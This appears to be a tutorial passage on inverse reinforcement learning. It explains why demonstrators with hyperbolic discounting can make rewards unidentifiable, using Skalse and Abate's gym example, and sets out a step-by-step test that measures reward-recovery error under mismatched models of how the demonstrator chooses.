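*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later gives 30. With $k=1$, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home without exercising.

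No exponential discounter with these rewards would buy a membership and then go home, because that costs 1 and gains nothing. A method that assumes exponential discounting must therefore attribute the behaviour to something else, such as the agent enjoying buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of agents with non-exponential discounting is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy. More data would not solve this, because their result already assumes that the agent's policy is known exactly.

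### The mismatch test

To find out how much a difference between the demonstrator's actual and assumed way of choosing affects a particular method, the tester can generate behaviour with one model of choice and infer the reward from it with another.

1. **Start with a matching demonstrator.** Use a problem with a state-only reward that passes the rank test. The error should be close to zero, so that any later increase comes from the mismatch.
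2. **Change one feature of the demonstrator in small steps.** Keep the reward and the environment the same.
3. **Run the standard method unchanged.** It should keep assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator with the original temperature, discount factor and transition probabilities.
4. **Record three scores.** Use the correlation with the true reward, a transfer test, and the difference between the fitted and observed policies. The last shows whether a user without the true reward could have noticed the problem.
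5. **Repeat on at least 100 problems.** Plot the median and the worst error against the size of the mismatch.

The two-state problem gives exact answers for checking the program. The true reward difference is 1, and the method assumes a temperature of 1, a discount factor of 0.5 and correct beliefs.

| Demonstrator | What the tester varies | Recovered difference |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Temperature $\lambda$, above 1 | $1/\lambda$ |
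| Nearly or strictly optimal | Temperature $\lambda$, lowered towards 0 | $1/\lambda$, without limit |
| Myopic | Discount factor $\gamma$, below 0.5 | $2\gamma$ |
| Hyperbolic | Discounting parameter $k$ | $2/(1+k)$ |
| Misinformed | Believed chance of success $p$ | $2p-1$ |

Every mismatch changes only the scale of the recovered reward, except for the misinformed demonstrator with $p$ below one half and the completely myopic one, which chooses at random. At $k=1$ the hyperbolic demonstrator is indistinguishable from the standard one, because each choice in the two-state problem affects only one later reward and the weights on more distant rewards never matter. Dense random problems are nearly as insensitive to discounting, since the effects of an action fade within a step or two. To detect discounting errors, the tester should use Garnets with few next states, or problems like the gym,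 in which effort comes before the benefit.

A hyperbolic demonstrator needs some further decisions. Its weights add up to infinity over an endless task, so the tester should fix the number of steps and use a version of the method for such tasks. The tester must also decide how the demonstrator deals with its changes of mind. It could stick to its original plan, replan at every step, or foresee that it will go home and never buy the membership. To vary the mismatch smoothly, the tester can give a reward $t$ steps away the weight

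$$(1-m)\,\gamma^t+\frac{m}{1+kt}$$

and raise $m$ from 0 to 1.

When the demonstrator is nearly optimal, the result depends on whether the method is given the exact policy or trajectories. A lower temperature only enlarges the reward recovered from the exact policy, but trajectories leave out the rarest actions. If the two-state demonstrator never heads for A in the trajectories, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, and the method's answer depends on when its search stops or how strongly it penalises large rewards.

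Different kinds of mismatch have different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. One option is the average difference between the demonstrator's action probabilities and those of a soft-optimal agent with the same reward. If the curve of reward error against this difference is steep, a small departure from the model causes a large error. If the fit to the policy stays good as the error rises, as it does for a myopic demonstrator with a state-only reward, someone applying the method to people would have no sign that anything was wrong.
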